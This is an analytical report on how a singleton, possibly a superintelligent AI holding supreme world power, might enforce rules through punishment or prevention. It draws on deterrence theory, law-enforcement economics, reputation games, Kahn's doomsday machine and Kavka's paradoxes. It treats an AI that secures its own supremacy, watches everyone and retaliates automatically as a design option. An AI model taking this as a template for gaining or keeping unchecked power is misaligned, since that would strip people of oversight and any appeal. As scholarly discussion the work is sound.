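# Should a singleton AI keep order by punishing violations or by preventing them?

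## What a singleton is, and two ways it could keep order

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea into debates about humanity's long-term future. The agency could be, for example, a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Any such agency will have rules that some people want to break. It could leave people free to act and reliably punish anyone who breaks a rule, or it could watch for signs of a coming violation and stop it before it takes effect. States already do some of each, and most of the thinking relevant to the choice comes from nuclear strategy, arms control, the economics of law enforcement and the philosophy of punishment.

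### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) takes the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. In his account, the agency at the top of a singleton could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

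Very different things could satisfy this definition. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. His oddest example is a moral code that enforces itself. The code tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough agents follow it, and provided that someone can check who complies, the remaining outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of a whole world society, Bostrom counts it as a singleton, although nobody is in charge. (Such a code keeps order by something close to punishment, since those who ignore it lose the favour of everyone else.)

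All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, for instance by ending an arms race that no participant can safely quit on its own. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He expects better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, to make one easier to establish, and widespread cryptography to make some types harder to establish.

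A singleton could let its inhabitants pursue their own conflicting goals, much as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton in particular might be almost impossible to notice in daily life, acting only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as basic security. Whether it could stay that unobtrusive depends a good deal on how it enforces those conditions.

### One weapon, two responses

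In this report, a subject is anyone under the singleton's rules, whether a person, a state, an organisation or another AI, and a violation is an act that the rules forbid. Suppose the rules forbid building a certain weapon that could kill everyone in a city. A subject has a workshop, a working design and most of the parts, and intends to finish the weapon within a month.

The most important step for a singleton that relies on retaliation is to announce in advance the sanction for anyone who builds such a weapon, say twenty years in prison. It doesn't stop anyone from building one. If the threat persuades a would-be builder to give up, nobody is punished. If she goes ahead, the singleton establishes who built the weapon and imposes the sanction, but only after the weapon exists.

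Under prevention, the singleton acts during the month and does not need to announce anything. It might block the sale of the last part, design machine tools that cannot cut the critical shape, or enter the workshop the day before assembly and take the parts away. The result does not depend on what the builder wants. The singleton may then let her go home, so she loses her parts but is not punished.

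In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling made a closely related distinction between brute force and coercion. He wrote that force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, whereas a threat to hurt needs a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose. The victim must also understand which behaviour will bring the pain and believe that compliance will avert it. A driver can bluff another driver at an intersection by threatening a collision, but the bluff fails against an empty vehicle. Schelling noted that societies mostly handle ordinary crime by threat, hurting criminals afterwards instead of surrounding every house with electric wire and armed guards.

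Prevention suits prohibitions better than duties because, as Schelling writes, "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." A singleton can take away a half-built weapon without the builder's help. But if its rules require every laboratory to report its stocks, it cannot physically make anyone write an honest report. It has to threaten those who don't, or send its own inspectors to count the stocks.

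The two methods also overlap, in ways that depend on which act the rules forbid. A singleton that arrests the builder after she finishes the weapon, but before she fires it, is punishing the building and preventing the firing. Prison can also both punish and prevent. Schelling pointed out that success means locking up many criminals if the aim is to keep them out of mischief, but few if the aim is to frighten people into obedience. In the running example, the violation is building the weapon, so retaliation is anything done to the builder after the weapon is complete, and prevention is anything that stops its completion.

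Bostrom's definition settles part of the choice between punishment and prevention. An agency that could punish attempts to overthrow it, but not stop them from succeeding, would soon cease to be a singleton. If a weapon could destroy the singleton, the singleton must have a reliable way to keep its builder from finishing or using it, unless the singleton's threats deter everyone from trying. The choice is more open for weapons that endanger only other subjects, and for the many lesser rules.

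### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Deterrence means getting someone not to attempt an act by changing what they expect to follow from it. Strategists divide it into two kinds, a distinction the American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Torsvoll (2017), in a review of the book, credits Snyder as the first to observe the distinction, in a shorter piece two years earlier. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens an adversary with unacceptable damage in response to an unwanted act. The standard example is nuclear missiles aimed at an invader's cities. In deterrence by denial, the defender tries to convince the adversary that the act will probably fail, typically by digging troops in along the border.

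Snyder distinguished both of these from defence. Yamashita quotes him in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* as saying that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. Prevention by a singleton can do both. When enforcers carry the parts out of the workshop, they remove the builder's capability. When other subjects learn that enforcers always come for the parts, many will see no point in starting, which is deterrence by denial. Prevention differs from punishment when a subject starts anyway. The threat of punishment has already failed to deter that person, but the enforcers can still take the parts.

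A formula that Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George makes the comparison more exact. An aggressor holds back when

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender responds, C is the aggressor's own cost, R is the damage that the aggressor expects to suffer, and B is the benefit of a successful attack. Yamashita warns that the formula is only a rough model. He uses it to contrast the two kinds of deterrence: with punishment p is generally low and R high, and with denial p is high and R low.

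Suppose the builder values the finished weapon at 90 units. Under the formula, the combined costs must exceed 10 units to stop her if the chance of a response is 0.9, and 810 units if the chance is 0.1.

However, the right-hand side counts the benefit only where no response comes, so it assumes that a response also wipes out the gain. That assumption fits interception, where the builder never gets her weapon, better than punishment, where a builder who has already used the weapon may keep whatever she wanted from it. The condition for punishment is then closer to p(C + R) > B, and at a probability of 0.9 the C + R needed to deter her rises from 10 units to 100. The difference matters most for an enforcer that hardly ever misses, as a singleton might be. If interception is certain, almost any loss will discourage an attempt, even the money spent on parts, whereas a certain punishment still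 has to outweigh everything the violator hoped to gain.

Some scholars doubt that denial is a form of deterrence. The political scientist John Sawyer argues this in an essay on terrorism, which Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Deterrence by Denial* (a 2021 collection) summarises. Punishment has an if-then form: if you do this, I will do that. Denial changes what an attacker can reach now, whether or not the defender has threatened anybody. The review also questions the evidence that denial changes minds, finding that the book's chapters on Israeli and Japanese missile defence describe the defences well enough but do not connect them to any enemy's decision to abandon an attack. That weakness counts against denial as a deterrent, but much less against prevention, which does not need to change anyone's mind.

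Another contributor to the collection, Martin Libicki, observes that attackers in cyberspace can learn whether a target is impenetrable only by trying to penetrate it. This bears on Bostrom's subtle enforcer, which would prevent violations but deter hardly anyone if it quietly spoiled every forbidden weapon and let each builder blame a faulty part. Subjects would keep trying, and the machine would have to succeed every time. Retaliation could not be kept equally secret, because a secret punishment frightens nobody else. A machine that punished violations could still stay out of sight most of the time, but its subjects would have to know it existed.

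### Both methods depend on surveillance

Both methods depend on the singleton finding out what its subjects are doing. It can punish the builder only if it knows that someone built the weapon and who it was, and it can intercept her only if it learns of the project in time.

Nuclear inspections already serve both purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and it describes its safeguards as both a warning system and a deterrent. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the formal objective of safeguards, which includes both timely detection of diversion and deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

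Punishment and prevention require different kinds of surveillance. A recording that investigators first watch six weeks later may help convict someone who built a banned device, but it comes too late to stop her. An alarm that sounds when anyone assembles certain parts could bring enforcers in time, even if they don't yet know who the person is. Some prevention needs less surveillance, because a machine tool that cannot make a necessary part stops everyone who tries to make it, whether or not they have been identified. Even then, someone has to check that no subject has found a way around the restriction.

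Detecting violations does not by itself deter them. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point while governments were negotiating a nuclear test ban and arguing mainly about how to detect cheating. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator who expects a net gain even if caught. In an article the following year, he asked what was to happen after detection. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé thought little of responses that only restored the military position that would have existed without the treaty, because they would let the cheater bet on "heads you lose, tails we're even" and risk nothing.

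Interception without a sanction offers the builder much the same bet. If the singleton stops her, she is roughly back where she began, and if it fails, she has the weapon. This hardly matters when interception never fails. When it sometimes fails, a patient builder can keep trying until she succeeds, so the singleton has a reason to punish attempts as well. The choice between retaliation and prevention is therefore mostly about how the singleton responds to what it detects, and it can both intercept and punish.

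### How a singleton differs from a rival state

Deterrence theory developed around states that could hurt each other, and some of its best-known difficulties come from that. Yamashita rates the probability of punishment as generally low because the punishing state will hesitate if its opponent can strike back with equally destructive weapons. Once the Soviet Union could hit the American mainland with nuclear weapons, Europeans began to doubt that the United States would use its own to defend them. The American threat had lost credibility, which is the degree to which others believe that a state will carry out its threat.

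A singleton has no equal, so it can punish violations without fearing for its survival or assembling a coalition. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian members little interest in restoring Iraq's, because states rarely bother to punish cheating that does not endanger them.

Iklé warned that a violator may hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response to a violation. Supreme power makes a singleton fairly hard to discourage, although a builder who has finished her weapon can still threaten to use it on other subjects, and a singleton that cares about them may hesitate. Supreme power helps less against circumvention, since a subject may still hide. It does not deter those willing to absorb any sanction, including the few actors whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic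 residual, who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves.

An authority that can punish violations may still be unwilling to do so. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) wondered whether anyone would believe threats of massive retaliation from an international authority policing a disarmed world, and whether it would have the resolve to respond to small, gradual aggression.

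Having no rivals also removes a safeguard. When one state punishes the wrong people or forbids harmless things, other states can object, intervene or take in those who flee. No outside power can do this under a singleton, and Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. Anyone the singleton wrongly punishes or stops can appeal only to the singleton.

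## How the threat of punishment deters

A singleton that relies on retaliation has to make potential violators expect to lose more than they would gain. The size of the sanction needed depends mostly on how likely the violator is to suffer it, a relation economists have studied in detail since the 1960s.

### Becker's model

In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Becker (1974) treated crime as a choice like any other. People commit an offence when they expect it to benefit them more than other uses of their time. Becker thought that criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose rather than in their basic motives.

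In the simplest version of the model, a subject gains b from a violation and suffers a sanction s with probability p. She keeps the gain even if the enforcer catches her. If she is risk neutral, meaning that she judges a gamble only by its average result, she holds back when

ps > b

An enforcer that sees almost every violation can deter people with light punishments. Suppose a violation is worth 100 units to someone. If the enforcer punishes one violation in a hundred, the sanction must exceed 10,000 units to deter them. If it punishes 99 in a hundred, a sanction above about 101 units is enough.

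The assumption that she keeps the gain affects only how the sanction is counted. If a thief has to return 100 units of stolen money, that counts as a sanction of 100, so when the probability of punishment is 99 per cent, the enforcer needs to add a fine of only about 1 unit. At 1 per cent, it would have to add 9,900. Some gains, such as the death of an enemy, can't be returned, so the whole sanction has to take another form.

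The probability p covers every step between the violation and the sanction. An enforcer that notices 99 per cent of violations but identifies the culprit in only half of those has a p just under 50 per cent, and needs a sanction of about 202. Subjects who doubt that it will carry out its threats will estimate p to be even lower.

Even when detection is nearly certain, a large gain requires a large sanction, and the enforcer can only estimate the gain. A sanction of 102 deters a subject who values the violation at 100 but not one who values it at 105. In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003), the legal economist Steven Shavell describes an act that earns the offender $1,000 and does $1,000,000 of harm. If a court sets the penalty equal to the gain but estimates the gain at $950, the offender still profits. Shavell prefers to base the penalty on the harm, which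 leaves a wide margin for error. A singleton that took this advice would punish the worst violations heavily even if it caught nearly everyone.

### Why rare, extreme sanctions look cheap

Becker pointed out that if deterrence were the only aim, an enforcer could raise the probability of punishment, p, close to 1, set the sanction, s, above the gain from the offence, and reduce offences "almost at will". But police and courts cost money. Since a risk-neutral subject responds only to the expected sanction, ps, the enforcer can halve the probability, double the sanction and deter the same offences at lower cost.

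Shavell gives an example in which each person owns $10,000. A violator loses $100 on average from a 10 per cent chance of a $1,000 fine, a 5 per cent chance of a $2,000 fine, or a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. The last option needs the fewest police, so the cheapest policy in this version of the model is to take everything from the few violators who are caught and leave the rest unpunished. Becker noted that English-speaking countries tended towards this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they punished convicts severely but caught few offenders.

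This argument depends on detection taking a lot of resources. If a singleton already runs a worldwide network of sensors and AI analysts, catching one more violator may take very few. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, considered the extreme case in which extra detection costs nothing and people dislike risk. The best policy in that case is to catch everyone and set the fine equal to the harm. A higher fine would discourage acts whose benefits exceed the harm, which they want people to go ahead with. A singleton that wanted to stop an act altogether would not have this reason to limit the fine. The calculation leaves out whatever people lose by being watched.

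Polinsky and Shavell also explain why extreme sanctions can be a bad idea where detection is expensive. Most people are risk averse, meaning that losing $1,000 hurts them more than twice as much as losing $500. They fear a 20 per cent chance of a $1,000 fine more than a 40 per cent chance of a $500 fine, although both cost $200 on average. Extreme sanctions deter them very well, but the risk of ruin is itself a burden on everyone exposed to it. In one of Shavell's illustrations, the best fine for someone who owns $10,000 might be only $300.

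The people exposed include some who have done nothing wrong. Let a be the chance that the enforcer clears a guilty person whom it has examined, and c the chance that it convicts an innocent one. Polinsky and Shavell show that a subject then holds back when

(1 − a − c)ps > b

Mistaken convictions weaken deterrence because someone who may be punished even without committing a violation has less to lose by committing one. If the rates of mistaken conviction and mistaken acquittal are both 5 per cent, the sanction needed when p is 99 per cent rises from about 101 to about 112.

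In this formula p is the chance that the enforcer examines a given person, as when police stop drivers at random for a breath test. An enforcer that raises p therefore examines more innocent people. Suppose that a million people obey the rule, and that the enforcer wrongly convicts one in a thousand of the innocent people it examines. It punishes 10 innocent people if p is 1 per cent and the sanction is 10,000, and 990 if p is 99 per cent and the sanction is 101. In both cases innocent people lose about 100,000 units in total.

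The total loss is the same, but people can bear small losses more easily, and an enforcer that discovers its mistake can repay them. Anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is a serious injustice, however small the penalty, will still prefer 10 wrongful convictions to 990.

Imprisonment also takes guards, buildings and years of people's lives, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the first years in prison may be the worst, because of the stigma and brutality, and because people care less about the distant future. If so, doubling a long sentence less than doubles the deterrence. An enforcer that halves its chance of catching people then has to more than double their sentences to deter as much as before, and the extra prison time may cost more than the enforcer saves on police.

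A further objection to making up for rare detection with severe punishment fits a singleton especially well. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (Shavell, 1991) gives in its abstract the example of a policeman on the beat, who can catch many types of offender on the same patrol. When all enforcement is of this general kind, the best sanctions are low for minor offences, rise with the harm, and become extreme only for the worst acts. A singleton's sensors would probably work like the policeman. If they can find a hidden weapons workshop, they can presumably also detect someone dumping rubbish, so the singleton does not need to deter dumping with ruinous punishments.

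### Marginal deterrence

Another drawback of extreme sanctions for minor crimes is that people who commit those crimes anyway have less reason to avoid worse ones. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, observed that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. If the law prescribes death for both minor assault and murder, it gives an attacker no reason to leave the victim alive. Stigler calls this missing incentive marginal deterrence, the extra deterrence that comes from punishing the worse of two crimes more heavily.

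The same arithmetic applies. Suppose that a subject is choosing between a lesser violation worth b₁ to her, with sanction s₁, and a greater one worth b₂, with sanction s₂, and that the enforcer is equally likely to catch either. She prefers the lesser one when

p(s₂ − s₁) > b₂ − b₁

If both carry the maximum sanction, the left side is zero, and she picks whichever violation she values more.

If the singleton imposes its maximum sanction on the weapon builder for buying the first forbidden part, she has nothing further to lose by finishing the weapon, or by using it when the enforcers arrive. To give her a reason to stop, the singleton has to increase the penalty at each stage and keep it low enough at the start that surrender is attractive. But Polinsky and Shavell note that discouraging the worst acts this way may require such mild penalties for lesser ones that more people commit them.

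Human police can also create marginal deterrence by putting more effort into the worst cases, for instance by searching harder for kidnappers who kill their victims than for those who don't. A singleton that already detected 99 per cent of all violations would have little scope for that, so it would have to vary the sanctions instead. If only 1 per cent of violations are detected, deterring one worth 100 units to the violator takes a sanction of 10,000, which may be all the violator has. At 99 per cent it takes a sanction of 101, so the enforcer can still punish worse acts more severely.

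### The ceiling on sanctions

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when people can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on safety, because it would never have to pay for most of the damage. In Shavell's model of strict liability, where people are liable for any accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care to avoid accidents, and care increases with wealth.

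The limit Shavell described for accidents also applies to deliberate violations. If m is the most that a subject can lose, no sanction will deter her unless p is greater than b/m. In Shavell's later example, a person with $5,000 would gain $100 from an act and has a 1 per cent chance of being caught. Even the largest possible fine would cost this person only $50 on average, so no fine can deter the act. Raising the probability above 2 per cent makes deterrence possible.

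Better detection therefore allows punishment to deter more violations, but only up to a point. Since p cannot exceed 1, a subject who values a violation more than everything she could lose will go ahead even if punishment is certain. The inequality does not include the harm to others, so a violation that would kill a million people is no easier to deter than one that would kill nobody, if the violator values the two equally and has the same amount to lose.

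Governments can raise the maximum penalty by threatening prison as well as fines. Polinsky and Shavell think this helps to explain why governments use prison for serious crime, since most criminals have little money. But even the threat of death does little to deter someone who is already dying. Almost by definition, the maximum penalty would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, and some AI agents may not respond to sanctions at all.

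Regulators sometimes deal with the ceiling by requiring people to own a minimum amount or buy insurance before they may do something dangerous. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such rules can lead to better decisions about risk, but may also shut out poorer people whose activities would do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance encourages care if the insurer can observe how careful its customers are, but gives them less reason to be careful if it cannot. A singleton could likewise demand a large deposit from anyone who wanted to run a laboratory with dangerous pathogens. This would make a careless owner more careful, but it would not stop one who was willing to die to cause harm.

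### Evidence on certainty and severity

In Becker's model, whether the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity depends on a person's attitude to risk. As Shavell explains, doubling the probability of punishment and doubling the sanction deter a risk-neutral person equally, but doubling the sanction deters a risk-averse person more. Becker concluded that if offenders respond more to certainty, they must like taking risks.

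Studies of human offenders suggest that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. Tyler's literature review, *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), ranked likelihood as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by speed and then severity. *Five Things About Deterrence* (US National Institute of Justice, 2016) concluded that even very harsh punishment deters poorly when criminals think they are unlikely to be caught.

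Explanations other than a taste for risk are possible. Shavell suggests that large sanctions lose their effect because people cannot pay them, and the National Institute of Justice says that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. People can also lose friends and standing when they are arrested, whatever sentence follows.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin, whose work the National Institute of Justice drew on, has reviewed the evidence several times. In *Deterrence* (2013), he found that extra police presence consistently reduced crime, while lengthening already long sentences had at most a modest effect. A later chapter with the same main title describes the studies he finds most convincing.

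Several studies test whether harsher sentences deter crime. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two convictions for certain serious crimes faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions with people who had one and had been tried for a second such crime but convicted of a lesser offence. The first group's arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors brought gun cases in federal courts, which imposed much longer sentences. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared the city with others that had followed similar trends and found no apparent effect on gun homicide.

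Other researchers studied what happens when young offenders reach adulthood and face harsher punishment. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at age 18 in Florida and found only a tiny change, which could easily have been chance. Randi Hjalmarsson found that when young American men came of age, their estimate of the chance of being jailed for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Her result is also slight evidence against certainty of punishment as a deterrent, since the men thought jail had become more likely.

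The evidence for certainty comes mostly from policing. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in which police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations but not at others. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Jonathan Klick and Tabarrok studied the centre of Washington, DC, during terrorism alerts, when police presence reportedly rose by half for reasons unrelated to local crime, and found that crime fell by a statistically significant amount. In Denmark in 1944, the German occupiers arrested the entire police force. Robbery then rose sharply, while fraud, which is less affected by visible policing, rose less.

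These results don't show that punishment itself deterred crime. Nagin distinguishes between police who catch offenders afterwards and police who act as sentinels, whose presence stops a crime from being attempted. He thinks sentinels account for most of the deterrence, and reports no evidence that faster responses to emergency calls led to more arrests. A thief who sees an officer outside a shop may fear prison, but may also expect the officer to step in before the theft succeeds, which is deterrence by denial. Much of the best evidence that certainty deters therefore supports visible prevention at least as well as punishment.

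### From human police to near-certain detection

No human police force has come close to catching 99 per cent of offenders. In American figures that Polinsky and Shavell cite from the 1990s, the chance of arrest was about 14 per cent for burglary and car theft, 16.5 per cent for arson and about 0.3 per cent for drunk driving. The policing studies therefore measure the effect of raising a low probability of arrest somewhat, and extending their results to 99 per cent takes a good deal of guesswork.

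One experiment in Nagin's chapter comes closer. Weisburd, Tomer Einat and Matt Kowalski randomly assigned people who had not paid court-ordered fines to different methods of enforcement. The threat of imminent jail was a powerful incentive to pay, even when the stay would be short, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Anyone who failed to pay faced a high chance of jail, so the result supports the idea that a mild but nearly certain sanction can work. But the court already knew who owed money, and the debtors could comply by paying, so the experiment does not show what people do when they can hide a forbidden project.

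Near-certain detection might deter better than the policing studies suggest. People respond to the risk they perceive, and ordinary offenders have only a vague idea of how likely they are to be caught. A singleton that caught almost everyone could make the risk obvious. It could also punish within hours. Light sanctions would also give violators less reason to evade punishment, because they would put far less effort into escaping a fine of 101 units than one of 10,000.

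There are also reasons to expect weaker deterrence. The people who still break rules under near-certain detection will not be typical of today's offenders. Some will act on impulse, and others will want the result more than they fear any punishment. Arrest also deters partly because it brings disgrace, which may fade if the singleton fines everyone for every small lapse.

How much it matters that a threat fails to deter some people depends on the rule. A threat that stopped 99 per cent of would-be thieves would be a remarkable success by human standards. But if a thousand people were tempted to build a weapon that could destroy a city, the same success rate would leave ten of them building it.

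## Whether the singleton would carry out its threats

The models in the previous section mostly assume that an enforcer that catches a violator imposes the sanction it announced. But by then the violation has happened, and imprisoning the weapon builder uses resources without undoing anything she has done. An enforcer that cared only about the future might do better to let her go, and subjects who foresee this have no reason to fear the threat.

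Some punishments escape this problem because they are worth imposing anyway. A fine can cover the cost of collecting it, and imprisoning someone who would otherwise build a second weapon stops them from building it. The philosopher David Lewis therefore set aside every case in which retaliation would serve a genuine purpose in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). Light sanctions also reduce the problem because they are usually less burdensome to impose, and a singleton that catches nearly everyone can often rely on them. The problem is greatest when a punishment is burdensome to impose and achieves nothing except keeping a promise to punish.

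### A game with two moves

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, the economists Kreps and Wilson (1982) analyse a short game between a monopolist and a firm that may enter its market. The same game fits a singleton and a subject. The subject moves first, and either obeys or violates a rule. If she violates it, the singleton either punishes her or lets it pass. These payoffs satisfy the conditions that Kreps and Wilson set:

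| What happens | Subject's payoff | Singleton's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She obeys | 0 | 2 |
| She violates, and the singleton lets it pass | 0.5 | 0 |
| She violates, and the singleton punishes her | −0.5 | −1 |

Backward induction solves such a game by starting with the last move. After a violation, the singleton gets 0 if it lets the violation pass and −1 if it punishes, so it lets the violation pass. The subject can work this out, so she violates, which gives her 0.5 instead of the 0 she would get for obeying. The singleton ends up with 0, although it would have had 2 if she had believed its threat.

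The game has another Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The singleton plans to punish any violation, and the subject obeys because she expects it to. Since she obeys, the singleton never has to punish her, so it loses nothing by planning to. Kreps and Wilson find this equilibrium less plausible because it depends on the subject expecting the singleton to punish a violation even though doing so would then be against its interests.

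### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten (1978) showed in *The chain store paradox* that, if everyone is fully rational, an enforcer with many subjects cannot count on deterring the rest by punishing the first few violators. In his game, a chain store faces a possible competitor in one market after another, and each competitor sees how the store treated the earlier ones.

Suppose a singleton faces 20 subjects in turn. If the twentieth breaks a rule, there is nobody left to deter, so the singleton doesn't punish her. She knows this, so she breaks the rule. Punishing the nineteenth would be worthwhile only if it changed what the twentieth did, which it can't, so the nineteenth breaks the rule too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth and everyone before her, so all 20 subjects break the rule and the singleton never punishes anyone.

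Even a long record of punishment would not make the threat credible. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that if the store had somehow fought every previous competitor, the next one would still be certain that the store would not fight it. In the abstract of an earlier version of his paper, Selten (1974) called the gap between this logic and plausible behaviour "disturbing", and thought that a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain what people do.

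### How a little doubt restores the threat

Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, found an answer that leaves everyone rational but makes subjects slightly unsure about the enforcer, which might enjoy punishing or follow a simple rule of always punishing. If it ever lets a violation pass, subjects learn that neither is true, and they all violate from then on. Even an enforcer that dislikes punishing will therefore punish early violators to keep subjects unsure.

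Even a tiny doubt can make most subjects obey. With the payoffs above, a subject violates only if she thinks the chance of punishment is at most a half. An enforcer that enjoys punishing always punishes. So if a subject violates and is punished, later subjects must at least double their estimate of the chance that the enforcer enjoys punishing. Starting from one in a thousand, ten doublings would take that estimate above 1, so at most ten subjects can have any chance of violating, however many there are. Kreps and Wilson find that these are the last ten, so in a line of a thousand subjects, roughly the first 990 obey even though the chance that the enforcer enjoys punishing is only one in a thousand.

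Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that reputation can still work when every subject knows the enforcer dislikes punishing, as long as they are unsure whether the other subjects know. Selten's argument needs this dislike to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. That is a strong assumption about a human enforcer, but an AI might make it true by publishing a full description of its goals. If those goals gave it no reason to punish for punishment's sake, publishing them could weaken its threats.

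### Reputation in an endless line of subjects

A singleton that expects to last has no final subject, because more people, organisations and AIs will always come along. Milgrom and Roberts show that an endless line of challengers can make a threat credible even when they have no doubt about the enforcer's motives. In the example, if one lenient response would lead all later subjects to violate, leniency saves the singleton 1 unit now but loses it 2 units with each later subject. The singleton will therefore punish as long as it values each encounter more than a third as much as the one before.

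However, they also find many other equilibria in the endless game. Subjects might expect leniency whatever has happened before, in which case punishing one of them achieves nothing. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) show in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that a little doubt removes this possibility too. They consider a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all the earlier play. If the opponents think there is some chance that this player always uses the strategy it would most like to commit to, then in every equilibrium a very patient player does almost as well as if it had committed. The result applies to games in which both sides move at the same time.

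A patient singleton, then, has a good reason to carry out its threats when people break everyday rules, but a weaker one when violations are rare. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it, so a singleton gains less from a reputation for punishing something that people attempt once a century, unless leniency there would lead people to expect it elsewhere.

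Reputation gives no reason to punish a violation that leaves nobody to deter, and these are the violations a singleton most needs to stop. If the builder's weapon destroys the singleton's power, or kills everyone but her, any surviving enforcer is like Selten's chain store in its last market, with no later challengers to deter.

Kreps and Wilson also study a single challenger who meets the enforcer many times, when each side is unsure whether the other would enjoy a fight. Both then have reputations to protect, so they may fight round after round, each hoping that the other will give in, even though both are almost certain to lose in the short run. Someone who expects to break one rule once has little to gain from such a fight, but a state, or an AI that expects to live under the singleton for centuries, might think it worthwhile.

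### Commitment and the doomsday machine

An enforcer can also make its threat credible by giving up the option not to punish. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) credits strategists, particularly Schelling, with noticing that someone who makes a threat may gain from being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information. Suppose that the singleton in the two-move game can no longer let a violation go unpunished. The subject then gets 0 if she obeys and −0.5 if she doesn't, so she obeys, and the singleton gets 2 instead of 0.

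Kavka mentions that the enforcer can arrange this by handing control of the sanction to people known to be eager to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme version of such a machine in 1960, in a passage that Air Force Magazine later reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). In his scenario, the United States spends perhaps $10 billion to bury a device that can destroy all human life and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device.

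Kahn's second version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, is closer to a singleton's legal system. The United States publishes a criminal code listing in detail everything the Soviet Union may not do, and announces that the computer will blow up the world if it detects any violation.

Kahn did not want anyone to build either machine. He argued that the Soviets would rush to build their own, and that the first paragraph of each side's code would probably forbid the other side's machine. A singleton has no rival who could do this. But Kahn also objected that a failure of deterrence "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", and that objection doesn't depend on having a rival.

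Kahn's machine combines an automatic response with an enormous sanction, but a singleton could automate its responses and keep the sanctions small. A computer that automatically freezes the bank account of anyone who buys a forbidden part is just as certain to carry out its threat as one that blows up the world. However, freezing accounts would do little to stop a violator who expects to have no use for money afterwards. Kahn's machine wouldn't stop everyone either. The people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who want to destroy civilization, could do so by committing a violation and triggering the machine.

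### Kavka's paradoxes

Someone without a machine to retaliate for them may have to become the sort of person who retaliates. Kavka asked what this would involve for a rational and morally good person in what he called a special deterrent situation. She can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, and the intention will very probably work. Retaliating would harm innocent people on a similar or smaller scale than the attack, and if the attack came anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka thought such situations would be rare, since bluffing is usually possible, but he thought nuclear deterrence might be one.

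He drew three paradoxical conclusions:

1. It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do. Most intentions matter because of the acts they lead to. An intention to retaliate can affect other people's behaviour by itself, and if it succeeds, the occasion for retaliating never comes.
2. A rational and good person cannot form this intention. She knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it, and gritting her teeth doesn't change them.
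3. It can therefore be right for her to try to corrupt herself, for example through a programme of re-education that leaves her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives.

Kavka adds that someone who is already vengeful enough to retaliate may do wrong by reforming.

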